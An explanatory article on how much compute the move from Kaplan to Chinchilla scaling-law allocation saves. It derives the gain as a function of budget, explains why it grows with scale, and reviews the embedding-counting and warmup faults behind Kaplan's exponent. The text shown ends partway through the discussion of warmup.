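# How much compute the shift from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling saves, and whether it counts as algorithmic progress

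## The two allocation rules and the measure of a gain

Scaling laws for language models are empirical formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, the amount of text it is trained on and the computation (compute) used in training. Developers use them to plan large training runs, which usually cost too much to repeat. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) advised developers to put extra compute mostly into larger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) found that model size and the amount of training text should grow together. This rule is called Chinchilla, after the model the team built to test it.

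A developer who switches from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule can reach the same prediction error with less compute. Published estimates of the saving range from 1.25× to 3.7×, and formulas extrapolated to present budgets give much larger savings. Whether a better split of a compute budget should count in statistics on algorithmic progress depends partly on how one defines the gain.

### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

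A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word or a fragment of a word; in the web text that Kaplan and colleagues used, a word averaged about 1.4 tokens. The predictions depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model's size, N, is the number of parameters. D is the number of tokens the model processes in pre-training, the stage in which it learns from bulk text. If the model processes a passage twice, its tokens count twice.

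The loss measures the model's prediction error. At every position in a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, averaged over the text, so a lower loss means better prediction. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 2 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens is e⁻², or about 14%.

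Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues derived a simple estimate of it. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the forward pass, which produces the prediction, costs about 2N operations per token. The backward pass, which computes the adjustment to every parameter, costs about twice that. The sum is 6N per token, and for the whole run

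C ≈ 6ND.

The 6ND estimate holds for dense transformers, the standard network design in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. It omits some smaller amounts of computation, such as the part that grows with the length of the passage the model reads at once. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations more fully for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and got totals within about 10% of 6ND each time. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers) out of N, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them, a difference that matters only in small models.

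Since C depends only on the product of N and D, the same compute budget can train many different models. With 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a developer could train a model with 10 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, one with 5 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, or one with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. The choice among these is the allocation, and the allocation with the lowest loss for its budget is compute-optimal. Both groups wanted to know how the compute-optimal N and D change as the budget grows.

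### The Kaplan rule

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that the model size N that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute C grows as C^0.73. Because C is proportional to the product of N and the number of tokens D, the exponents for N and D must add up to 1, so D grows as C^0.27.

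Under this rule, a tenfold increase in compute calls for a model about 5.4 times as large (10^0.73) but only about 1.9 times as many tokens (10^0.27). Kaplan and colleagues rounded these figures to 5 and 2, and Hoffmann and colleagues gave 5.5 and 1.8 when describing the same rule. The imbalance grows as compute increases. A thousandfold increase calls for 155 times the parameters but only 6.5 times the tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter falls by a factor of 24.

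The rule was based on the finding that larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that they could reach a low loss with the least compute by training a very large model and stopping early, at a loss about 10% above the level where it would eventually settle. They wrote in their discussion, "Big models may be more important than big data." The modest increase in tokens would hardly lengthen training, since most of it could go into larger batches, the groups of tokens processed in parallel between parameter updates. The number of updates grew only as C^0.03.

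### The Chinchilla rule

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best allocation in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for four different lengths and picked the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, varied the model size within each, and found the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted a formula for the loss to all the final results. The three methods gave exponents for N of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 in the Kaplan rule.

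Under the Chinchilla rule, the best N and D both grow roughly as C^0.5. Ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as many parameters and tokens, and a thousand times the compute means about 32 times as many of each. The ratio stays roughly constant at about 20 tokens per parameter. The first method's projections are 8 billion tokens for a 400-million-parameter model, 205 billion for a 10-billion-parameter model, and 21 trillion for a trillion-parameter model.

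At 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N. Substituting this into C ≈ 6ND gives C ≈ 120N², so the best N is the square root of C/120. Hoffmann and colleagues put the training compute of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. For that amount of compute, the formula gives 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which is almost exactly the size and training data of Chinchilla, the model they then trained.

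*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that training on 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may prefer to train a smaller model on far more text, because each answer from it costs less.

#### The loss function

The formula from the third method carries most of the calculations about the gain:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

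E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because natural text is never fully predictable, and its size depends on the data. A model's loss above E is its reducible loss, which the formula splits into two parts. A/N^α is the penalty for finite size, since a transformer with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor even after perfect training. B/D^β is the penalty for finite training, since a real run makes a limited number of updates on a limited sample of text. The exponents α and β set how fast each penalty shrinks as N and D grow.

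Two sets of values for the five constants are in use. Hoffmann and colleagues published the first in the Chinchilla paper. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) obtained the second in *Chinchilla scaling* by reconstructing part of the original data from that paper's plots and refitting the same formula.

| | E | A | α | B | β | Best N grows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published constants | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | C^0.46 |
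| Refitted constants | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | C^0.51 |

Besiroglu and colleagues found that the published constants fit the reconstructed data poorly and conflicted with the 20-to-1 ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. The refitted constants agree with that ratio and with the other two methods, which is a good reason to prefer them, though many later calculations use the published ones. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, report results for both sets.

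The published and refitted constants differ mainly in the data penalty. Halving it takes about 12 times as many tokens with the published constants, but less than 7 times as many with the refitted ones. Halving the size penalty takes between 7 and 8 times as many parameters with either set.

For the three models trained with 6 × 10²¹ FLOP each, the formula with the published constants gives a loss of 2.19 at 10 billion parameters, 2.18 at 5 billion, and 2.22 at 1 billion. In the largest model the data penalty (0.34) is about twice the size penalty (0.16), and in the smallest the ratio is nearly reversed. The differences in loss are small, so a moderate error in allocation does little harm. Kaplan and colleagues had found a similar result in their own fits, where models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needed only about 20% more compute.

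The error was larger at Gopher's scale. With the published constants again, Gopher's 280 billion parameters give a size penalty of 0.05, and its 300 billion training tokens give a data penalty of 0.25. Chinchilla, which is smaller but trained on more text, has penalties of 0.08 and 0.16, so its predicted loss is about 0.06 nats lower. The refitted constants reduce that advantage to about 0.03 nats, so any estimate of the new rule's benefit depends on which constants are used.

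### What developers did

The change is plain in the figures for four well-known models. The last column applies C ≈ 6ND.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Gopher (DeepMind, 2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
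| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |

The GPT-3 figures come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), those for Gopher and Chinchilla from Hoffmann and colleagues, and those for PaLM from the architecture catalogue *Transformer models* (2023). *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) instead lists 325 billion tokens for Gopher, which would raise its compute to 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues treat Gopher and Chinchilla as having the same compute budget, but with the token counts they report, 6ND is about 17% higher for Chinchilla. That difference is tolerable for most purposes, but it matters when some estimates put the gain at 1.25×.

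GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM did not follow the Kaplan exponents closely. OpenAI trained all eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million parameters up, on the same 300 billion tokens, and several developers kept to roughly that number as their models grew. Megatron-Turing NLG had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but was trained on slightly fewer tokens, 270 billion. PaLM departed from the exponents in the other direction, toward more tokens. It used about eight times the compute of GPT-3. Under the Kaplan exponents, that increase would mean 4.6 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens, but Google chose 3.1 times the parameters and 2.6 times the tokens. "The old way" can therefore mean either the Kaplan formula or what laboratories did before they adopted the Chinchilla rule, and the measured gain may depend on which is the baseline.

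### Compute-equivalent gain

A difference of 0.03 or 0.06 nats is hard to interpret. With the best allocation, doubling the compute removes only 10 to 12% of the reducible loss, so a small improvement in loss can be worth a good deal of money. Researchers therefore convert improvements into compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same loss, relative to an older method, the reference method. Suppose, with invented numbers:

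- The reference method needs 10²² FLOP to reach a loss of 2.2.
- The new method needs 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach the same loss, so the gain is 10²² ÷ (4 × 10²¹) = 2.5.

That is the gain at one budget, and it may differ at others. If the new method could match a reference run of 10²⁴ FLOP with 2 × 10²³, the gain there would be 5. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore distinguish a single multiplier from a function of compute. For the two allocation rules, they write the function as M(C), where a run of size C under the Kaplan rule reaches the same loss as a run of size C/M(C) under the Chinchilla rule. C is the reference method's budget, so in the invented example M(10²²) = 2.5 and M(10²⁴) = 5.

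For some improvements the gain function is nearly flat, so a developer can estimate the gain on large models from one measurement on small ones. Gundlach and colleagues found little change with scale when they compared two common optimizers, the procedures that adjust the parameters. But the gain from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with transformers grew with scale. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 2.5, which takes more compute to reach. If one method's loss stops falling before it reaches the target, no amount of compute will produce a match, and the gain function has no value at that target.

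The gain from switching from Kaplan's allocation rule to Chinchilla's is likely to vary with the compute budget because the rules have different exponents. Even if they prescribe nearly the same model size at one budget, they diverge as the budget rises, and the penalty for following the wrong one rises too. A statement such as "Chinchilla scaling saves a factor of three" is therefore incomplete without a budget and a reference method.

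People measure algorithmic progress to separate AI improvements due to better methods from those due to larger budgets, and to forecast how much each will contribute. Such a measure compares only the compute that two methods need to reach the same loss, so it can include gains from a change in allocation. Gundlach and colleagues count the split between data and parameters as part of the training algorithm, alongside network design and optimizers, even though changing it alters only two numbers, N and D.

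## How the gain is calculated and why it grows with the budget

Gundlach and colleagues derive the gain function M(C) algebraically in an appendix, without training any models. They assume that the Chinchilla loss function, with its published constants, correctly relates loss to parameters and tokens. They use it to calculate the loss of a run that follows the Kaplan rule with compute budget C, and then the smallest budget that could have reached the same loss. M(C) is the ratio of the two budgets.

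### The least compute for a given loss

Since C = 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget who chooses N has also chosen D = C/(6N). Raising N by 1% lowers the size penalty A/N^α by about α percent of its value, which is 0.34% with the published constants. The number of tokens must then fall by 1%, which raises the data penalty B/D^β by about β percent of its value, or 0.28%. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel:

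αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In a compute-optimal run the two penalties therefore keep the same proportion at every budget. The size penalty makes up β/(α+β) of the reducible loss, or 45%, and the data penalty the other 55%. Hoffmann and colleagues solve the condition for N and D:

N_opt = G (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt = (1/G) (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

With the published constants, G is about 1.34. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the best model has 1.8 billion parameters and is trained on 91 billion tokens. Its penalties are 0.29 nats for limited model size and 0.35 nats for limited data, so its reducible loss is 0.64 nats.

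When N_opt and D_opt go back into the loss function, both penalties fall as the same power of C, with exponent αβ/(α+β), and they add up to a single power law:

L − E = 1,071 / C^0.1535

Solving for C gives the least compute that can reach a loss L:

C = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − E)^6.51

So reaching a reducible loss of 1 nat takes 5.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and halving the reducible loss takes 91 times as much compute. Because the exponent is 6.51, a 1% difference in reducible loss corresponds to a 7% difference in compute, and a 10% difference corresponds to a factor of 1.9.

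### The same loss under the Kaplan rule

Kaplan and colleagues gave a scale for their rule as well as an exponent. The best model for one petaflop/s-day, which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, has 1.3 billion parameters. Gundlach and colleagues convert the units and use C = 6ND to get the tokens:

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

Under this allocation the Chinchilla loss function gives a reducible loss of

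L_K − E = 28,738 / C^0.2482 + 20.34 / C^0.0756

The term with 28,738 is the size penalty and the other is the data penalty. The gain is the budget C divided by the least compute that reaches the same loss:

M(C) = C × (L_K − E)^6.51 / (5.4 × 10¹⁹)

At 10²³ FLOP, for example, the Kaplan rule calls for 224 billion parameters and only 74 billion tokens. The size penalty is 0.056 nats and the data penalty 0.371, which makes 0.427 in all. A compute-optimal run reaches 0.427 with 1.37 × 10²² FLOP, so the gain is 7.3. The same steps at other budgets give:

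| Budget C (FLOP) | N, Kaplan rule | Best N | Reducible loss, Kaplan rule | Lowest reducible loss | M(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 269 million | 228 million | 1.297 | 1.296 | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion | 645 million | 0.938 | 0.910 | 1.2 |
| 10²¹ | 7.8 billion | 1.8 billion | 0.702 | 0.639 | 1.8 |
| 10²² | 42 billion | 5.2 billion | 0.541 | 0.449 | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 224 billion | 15 billion | 0.427 | 0.315 | 7.3 |
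| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion | 41 billion | 0.344 | 0.221 | 18 |
| 10²⁵ | 6.5 trillion | 117 billion | 0.280 | 0.155 | 46 |

The 3.7× at the top of the published range is the value of this function at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

The two loss columns show that the gap between the rules hardly changes between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, going from 0.11 to 0.12 nats, yet the compute-equivalent gain rises from 7.3 to 46. The gain rises because the same reduction in loss takes more compute at larger budgets. The Kaplan run's reducible loss is 36% above the lowest possible value at 10²³ FLOP and 80% above it at 10²⁵, because that lowest value has halved in the meantime. Past about 10²⁵ FLOP the gap in nats even begins to shrink, while the gain keeps rising. The benefit of the Chinchilla rule therefore levels off when measured in loss but accelerates when measured in compute.

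The multiplier also depends on which run has the budget C. In M(C), C is the budget of the Kaplan run, so M(10²³) = 7.3 means that a Kaplan developer with 10²³ FLOP could have got the same result from Chinchilla scaling with 7.3 times less compute. To match a *Chinchilla* run of 10²³ FLOP, a Kaplan developer would need about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 26 times as much. Both multipliers come from the same pair of curves, and they would be equal if the gain did not depend on scale. Here they differ by a factor of 3.6, so a quoted multiplier is ambiguous unless the reader knows which run has the stated budget.

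### The cost of a model of the wrong size

There is a shorter way to the same function, and it makes the growth easier to understand. Let k be the oversize factor, the size of the model a developer trains divided by the best size for that budget:

k = N / N_opt

At a fixed budget, a model k times too large gets k times too few tokens. Its size penalty is the optimal one multiplied by k^(−α), and its data penalty is the optimal one multiplied by k^β. Since the optimal penalties stand in the proportion β to α, the reducible loss is h(k) times the lowest possible, where

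h(k) = (β k^(−α) + α k^β) / (α + β)

The lowest reducible loss falls as C to the power αβ/(α+β), so the compute that this mistake wastes is

M = h(k)^((α+β)/(αβ))

This expression does not contain C, E, A or B, so a model four times the best size wastes the same fraction of a small budget as of a large one. A and B matter only because they help determine that size.

With the published constants, a model four times too large has a size penalty 38% lower and a data penalty 47% higher than the best model. The net effect is a reducible loss 9% above the minimum, and raising 1.09 to the power 6.51 gives a factor of about 1.76. The refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues give somewhat higher costs:

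| Oversize factor k | Compute wasted, published constants | Compute wasted, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.05× | 1.06× |
| 2 | 1.16× | 1.19× |
| 4 | 1.76× | 1.94× |
| 10 | 4.3× | 5.65× |
| 20 | 10× | 16× |
| 50 | 40× | 77× |

A developer who misses the best size by a factor of two loses less than a fifth more compute, which is hardly noticeable next to the other uncertainties in a training run. A factor of ten is another matter. Near the optimum the curve is flat because the first-order effects of a change in size cancel there, and what remains is quadratic in the logarithm of k:

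ln M ≈ ((α+β)/2) × (ln k)²

Doubling a small error in model size (on the logarithmic scale) thus roughly quadruples ln M. When k is very large, the size penalty is negligible next to the data penalty, and M grows as a power of k, with exponent (α+β)/α, which is 1.8 with the published constants. Making the model too small wastes about as much compute as making it too large. A model half the best size needs 16% more compute to reach the same loss with the published constants, and 18% more with the refitted ones.

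All that remains is to find how k depends on the budget. The Kaplan rule raises N as C^0.73, and the published constants raise the best N as C^0.45. The ratio is

k = (C / 5.5 × 10¹⁸)^0.278

So k grows as a power of the budget, nearly doubling with each tenfold increase in compute. It is 1.2 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 4.3 at 10²¹, 15 at 10²³ and 55 at 10²⁵. The error in the Kaplan rule's exponent stays the same, but its effect compounds as the budget grows. This moves a developer who follows the rule from the flat part of the wasted-compute curve toward the steep part, which is the whole reason the gain grows.

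The table of M(C) applies to a developer who follows the Kaplan formula exactly, which OpenAI did not do with GPT-3. At GPT-3's budget of about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, the formula calls for some 520 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. That model would be 21 times the best size under the published constants, and its waste would be 11×. The actual GPT-3 is about 7 times the best size, and its waste by the same function is 3×.

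Gundlach and colleagues remark that the gain stays below 10× over much of the range of compute in contemporary machine learning. This holds for the many small models that researchers train. But their own function passes 10× at about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a little below GPT-3's budget, so the gain would have exceeded 10× for the largest models from 2020 onward if their developers had kept to the formula.

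### Why the curves first converge and then diverge

On a logarithmic plot of model size against compute, each rule is a straight line. The slopes differ, so the lines cross once, at 5.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that budget, both rules give about 174 million parameters and 5.3 billion tokens, and k and the gain both equal 1.

Below the crossover, the Kaplan rule prescribes models that are too small. With the same constants, M is 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 1.5 at 10¹⁷ and 1.07 at 10¹⁸, and it starts to rise again only after the crossover. Gundlach and colleagues note this pattern in their plot of the two loss curves, where the efficiency gap first converges and then diverges. The two lines cross, so the error in model size shrinks to zero at the crossover and then grows again as the Kaplan models become too large.

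The lowest achievable reducible loss falls as C^−0.154. Under the Kaplan rule, the size penalty falls faster, as C^−0.248, and the data penalty more slowly, as C^−0.076. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the models are too small, so the size penalty is larger than the data penalty (3.1 nats against 1.3). The rule enlarges the models quickly, so the Kaplan loss falls faster than the optimal loss until the two are equal at the crossover. After that, the data penalty dominates and the rule adds tokens too slowly to reduce it quickly, so the Kaplan loss falls more slowly than the optimal loss. The two loss curves have the same slope at the crossover and touch without crossing, because no allocation can beat the optimal one.

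That explains why small experiments would have had trouble exposing the error in Kaplan's rule. From 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, the gain never exceeds 1.22. The crossover lies well inside the range of model sizes that Kaplan and colleagues trained, which ended at 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters. Near the crossover, their rule chose nearly the right size even though its slope was wrong.

The exact position of the crossover is uncertain. Kaplan's N excludes embedding parameters, but the loss function includes them, and the derivation substitutes one count for the other. A transformer 1,024 units wide with Kaplan's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has about 51 million embedding parameters, which would make a 174-million-parameter model about 30% larger. However, making a model 1.3 times too large wastes only 2% of the compute, so the mismatch can shift the crossover without much changing the gain near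 it.

### The limit at large budgets

As the budget grows, the data penalty's share of the Kaplan run's reducible loss rises from 57% at 10¹⁹ FLOP to 75% at 10²¹, 87% at 10²³ and 94% at 10²⁵. In the limit, the size penalty becomes negligible and the reducible loss follows a single power law.

Under the Kaplan rule D grows as C^0.27, so the data penalty falls as C^(−0.27β). The least compute for a given loss depends on that loss to the power −(α+β)/(αβ). When the two exponents multiply, β cancels, and a compute-optimal run needs only C^(0.27(α+β)/α) to match the Kaplan run. Dividing C by that amount gives

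M(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.27(α+β)/α)

With the published constants the exponent is 0.51. The oversize factor leads to the same place, since k grows as C^0.278 and M as k^1.82 once k is large, and 0.278 × 1.82 is 0.51. Every hundredfold increase in compute then multiplies the gain by about ten. (With the refitted constants the exponent is 0.45.)

Gundlach and colleagues give this limit as an approximation, M(C) = 6.13 × 10⁻¹² × C^0.508, and suggest it for budgets from roughly 10²³ FLOP, which is too low a threshold. The approximation gives 3.0 at 10²³ FLOP, where their full expression gives 7.3, and 31 instead of 46 at 10²⁵. The gap arises because the approximation drops the size penalty. That penalty makes up only 13% of the reducible loss at 10²³ FLOP, but the exponent of 6.51 magnifies the effect of omitting it. The approximation comes within 10% of the full expression only near 10²⁹ FLOP. The full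 formula is hardly longer and is the better choice for real budgets.

Gundlach and colleagues also state that the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling depends on scale but is not a simple change of exponent, unlike the move from LSTMs to transformers. They fit separate power laws to the reducible loss of LSTMs and of transformers, with exponents of 0.067 and 0.093. If both fits hold, the gain from moving to transformers is a power of compute at every budget, with exponent 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, and two measurements are enough to determine that power law.

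The gain from reallocation has no such constant exponent. Its local slope, the power of C at which M is growing, is 0.03 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 0.23 at 10²¹, 0.36 at 10²³ and 0.44 at 10²⁵. The statement is therefore right over the range in the table. It also matters in practice, because a researcher who measured the slope correctly at 10²¹ and extended it in a straight line would predict a gain of about 15 at 10²⁵, a third of what the formula gives.

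In the limit of large budgets, the Kaplan run's reducible loss falls as C^−0.076 and the optimal run's as C^−0.154, so the gain grows as a power law with exponent 0.51. The change of rule is therefore better described as a change of exponent, which the size penalty masks at the budgets anyone has used. Under these assumptions the gain has no ceiling, which the table doesn't show, even if nobody ever reaches the budgets where the exponent would be visible.

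### What the figures rest on

The least visible assumption in the derivation by Gundlach and colleagues is that Kaplan's C is a developer's actual compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues state their rule in terms of C_min, the compute a run would need if its batches were very small. Small batches waste the least compute but take a long time, so Kaplan and colleagues regarded a larger size, the critical batch size, as a roughly optimal compromise between time and compute. A run at that size needs twice C_min to reach the same loss. A developer with a budget of C who trains at the critical batch size should therefore put C/2 into the formula, but Gundlach and colleagues put in C.

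Hoffmann and colleagues evidently read the rule the other way. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, they give Kaplan's optimal size as 4.68 billion parameters, whereas the formula above gives 7.8 billion. Halving the budget and then applying Kaplan's scale and exponent gives exactly 4.68 billion.

Halving the budget makes every Kaplan model 40% smaller, which lowers k. The crossover rises to 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the gain falls from 1.8 to 1.3 at 10²¹ FLOP, from 7.3 to 3.9 at 10²³, and from 46 to 21 at 10²⁵. Halving the budget is arguably the more faithful reading, since it describes how Kaplan and colleagues expected people to train. The limiting exponent stays at 0.51 because a constant factor in N changes the curve's height but not its final slope.

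Even rounding the constants changes the calculated gain. Hoffmann and colleagues use their fitted loss function to project a best size of 40 billion parameters for Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. The printed constants, with exponents rounded to two decimals, give 32 billion. The gain at that budget is 14 with the printed constants, and would be 10 with a best size of 40 billion.

The table's rows for the largest budgets are also far from any measurement. The nine fixed budgets in the Chinchilla experiments ended at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the only comparable large-scale runs were Gopher and Chinchilla. The ratio of tokens to parameters is perhaps a bigger problem than the distance in compute. The Kaplan run at 10²⁵ FLOP would have 6.5 trillion parameters and 258 billion tokens, or one token for every 25 parameters, while even Gopher had about one token per parameter. The loss function may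 well hold at that ratio, but nobody fitted it to models with so little data per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that the best N falls below a straight power law at high budgets, so they may have overestimated the best size for large models. If so, the true oversize factors are larger than those in the table.

Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that their formulas contradict one another at large budgets, because the data grow so slowly that the loss predicted from compute eventually falls below the lowest loss predicted for that much data. They estimated that this happens at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days (8.6 × 10²³ FLOP), give or take a factor of ten, and said that the scaling laws must break down at or before that point. The gain of 46 at 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore measured against a developer who applies the Kaplan rule beyond its stated limit.

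The curve for extra compute as a function of k has better support, because Kaplan and colleagues derived a similar one from a different formula, fitted to learning curves. Their curve compares a model's size with the best size for the same *loss* instead of the same budget, and it gives 2.8 times the compute for a model ten times too large. Converted to the same comparison, the Chinchilla loss function gives 2.7 with the published constants and 2.9 with the refitted ones. For a model 2.2 times too large, the figures are 20%, 17% and 19% more compute, in the same order. Kaplan and colleagues warned against using their curve for very large models, yet even at a factor of fifty it gives 9.4 times the compute, against 9.2 and 10.3 from the Chinchilla function with the two sets of constants. The two groups disagreed about the best size, but their results agree closely on how much extra compute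 a model of the wrong size needs.

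## Why the Kaplan rule misled, and experiments that compare the rules

The derivation of M(C) assumes that the Chinchilla loss function is correct, so the Kaplan rule is wrong by assumption. But Kaplan and colleagues trained real models, and their power law fitted those models well. In 2024, two groups independently investigated why careful measurements gave an exponent of 0.73 if the best exponent is near 0.5. One group reanalysed published results, and the other repeated the Kaplan experiments.

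### Embeddings in small models

Pearce and Song trace most of the discrepancy to the way Kaplan and colleagues counted. They left the embedding parameters out of both model size and compute, because models of different depths then fell on a single trend line. In a small model the embeddings can outnumber everything else, since they grow in proportion to the network's width, while the other parameters grow roughly as the cube of the width when depth and width increase together. Pearce and Song fitted this relation to the model sizes in the Chinchilla study:

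total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

Here N is the number of non-embedding parameters. The two parts are equal when N is about 10 million, and the smallest Kaplan model had an N of 768.

Suppose the non-embedding part of a model grows from 1 million to 10 million parameters. The embeddings grow from 4.7 million to 10.2 million, so the whole model grows from 5.7 million to 20 million. A researcher who ignores the embeddings records a tenfold increase when the model has become only 3.5 times as large.

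The omission also shifts the apparent optimum. Adding 1% to the non-embedding part of the smaller model adds less than 0.5% to its total size, so the loss falls very little, but the compute estimate rises by the full 1%. Tiny models trained on very many tokens therefore look best at small budgets, so the line of best model size against compute starts too low and climbs too steeply.

Pearce and Song substituted their relation into the Chinchilla loss function and derived the exponent at each model size. With the refitted constants, their formula gives:

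| Non-embedding parameters | Embeddings as a share of all parameters | Local exponent for the best N |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 96% | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 1% | 0.52 |

A researcher can fit a power law to this curve even though no single power law describes it. Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion (excluding embeddings), which is roughly the Kaplan range, and fitted a power law to the best ones. The exponent was 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the published ones. By the top of that range the local exponent has already fallen to 0.53, so a line with slope 0.73 becomes inaccurate as soon as it is extended to larger models.

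The same simulation roughly reproduces a second disagreement. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls with compute as C^−0.057, while the Chinchilla results imply that reducible loss falls as C^−0.155 or C^−0.178, depending on the constants. Fitting the simulated data as Kaplan did, without a term for irreducible loss, gives exponents of −0.066 and −0.069.

The simulation starts from the Chinchilla loss function, so it can show only that the Kaplan result is expected if Chinchilla is right. It also applies that function to models with under a thousand parameters, although the smallest model in the Chinchilla study had tens of millions. Pearce and Song also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters each, including embeddings. From the same runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. These results support the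 simulation, although the models were very small and read only 16 tokens at a time.

### Repeating the Kaplan experiments

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence. The researchers reproduced the Kaplan result with new training runs, then corrected the faults behind it one at a time. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in over 900 runs, and compared them at twelve compute budgets from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They used two datasets. OpenWebText2, with about 30 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, resembles the Kaplan data. RefinedWeb, with about 600 billion tokens from a general web crawl, resembles the largest part of the Chinchilla data.

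Kaplan and colleagues used the same batch size, about 524,000 tokens, for most of their runs, and the uncorrected results gave an exponent of 0.88. They knew that this batch was inefficient for small models, so they calculated how much compute each run would have needed with small batches, which lowered the exponent to 0.73.

| Set-up, each step keeping the earlier corrections unless noted | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
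|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan set-up | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, decay removed again | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The last column shows how much the best ratio varies across the budgets. The variation shrinks from a factor of almost 200 until the ratio is nearly constant, as in the Chinchilla rule.

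The first correction concerns the same omission that Pearce and Song identified, which Porian and colleagues trace more exactly to the network's last layer. Looking up a token in the embedding table takes almost no arithmetic, but the last layer, which turns the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, takes as much arithmetic per parameter as any other layer. Kaplan's models probably used one table for both purposes, and Porian and colleagues suggest that this is why Kaplan's compute count left out the last layer along with the embeddings. Leaving it out understates the compute of their smallest model by over 90% and of their largest by about 8%.

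Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate (the size of the parameter updates) rises gradually to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 updates of warmup for every model, or about 1.57 billion tokens. For small models, that was at least as long as the best training run. These models had to process more tokens than they otherwise needed just to finish warmup, so the best number of tokens looked too high at small compute budgets and seemed to grow slowly as budgets increased. Nearly all the added compute therefore appeared to belong in larger models. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

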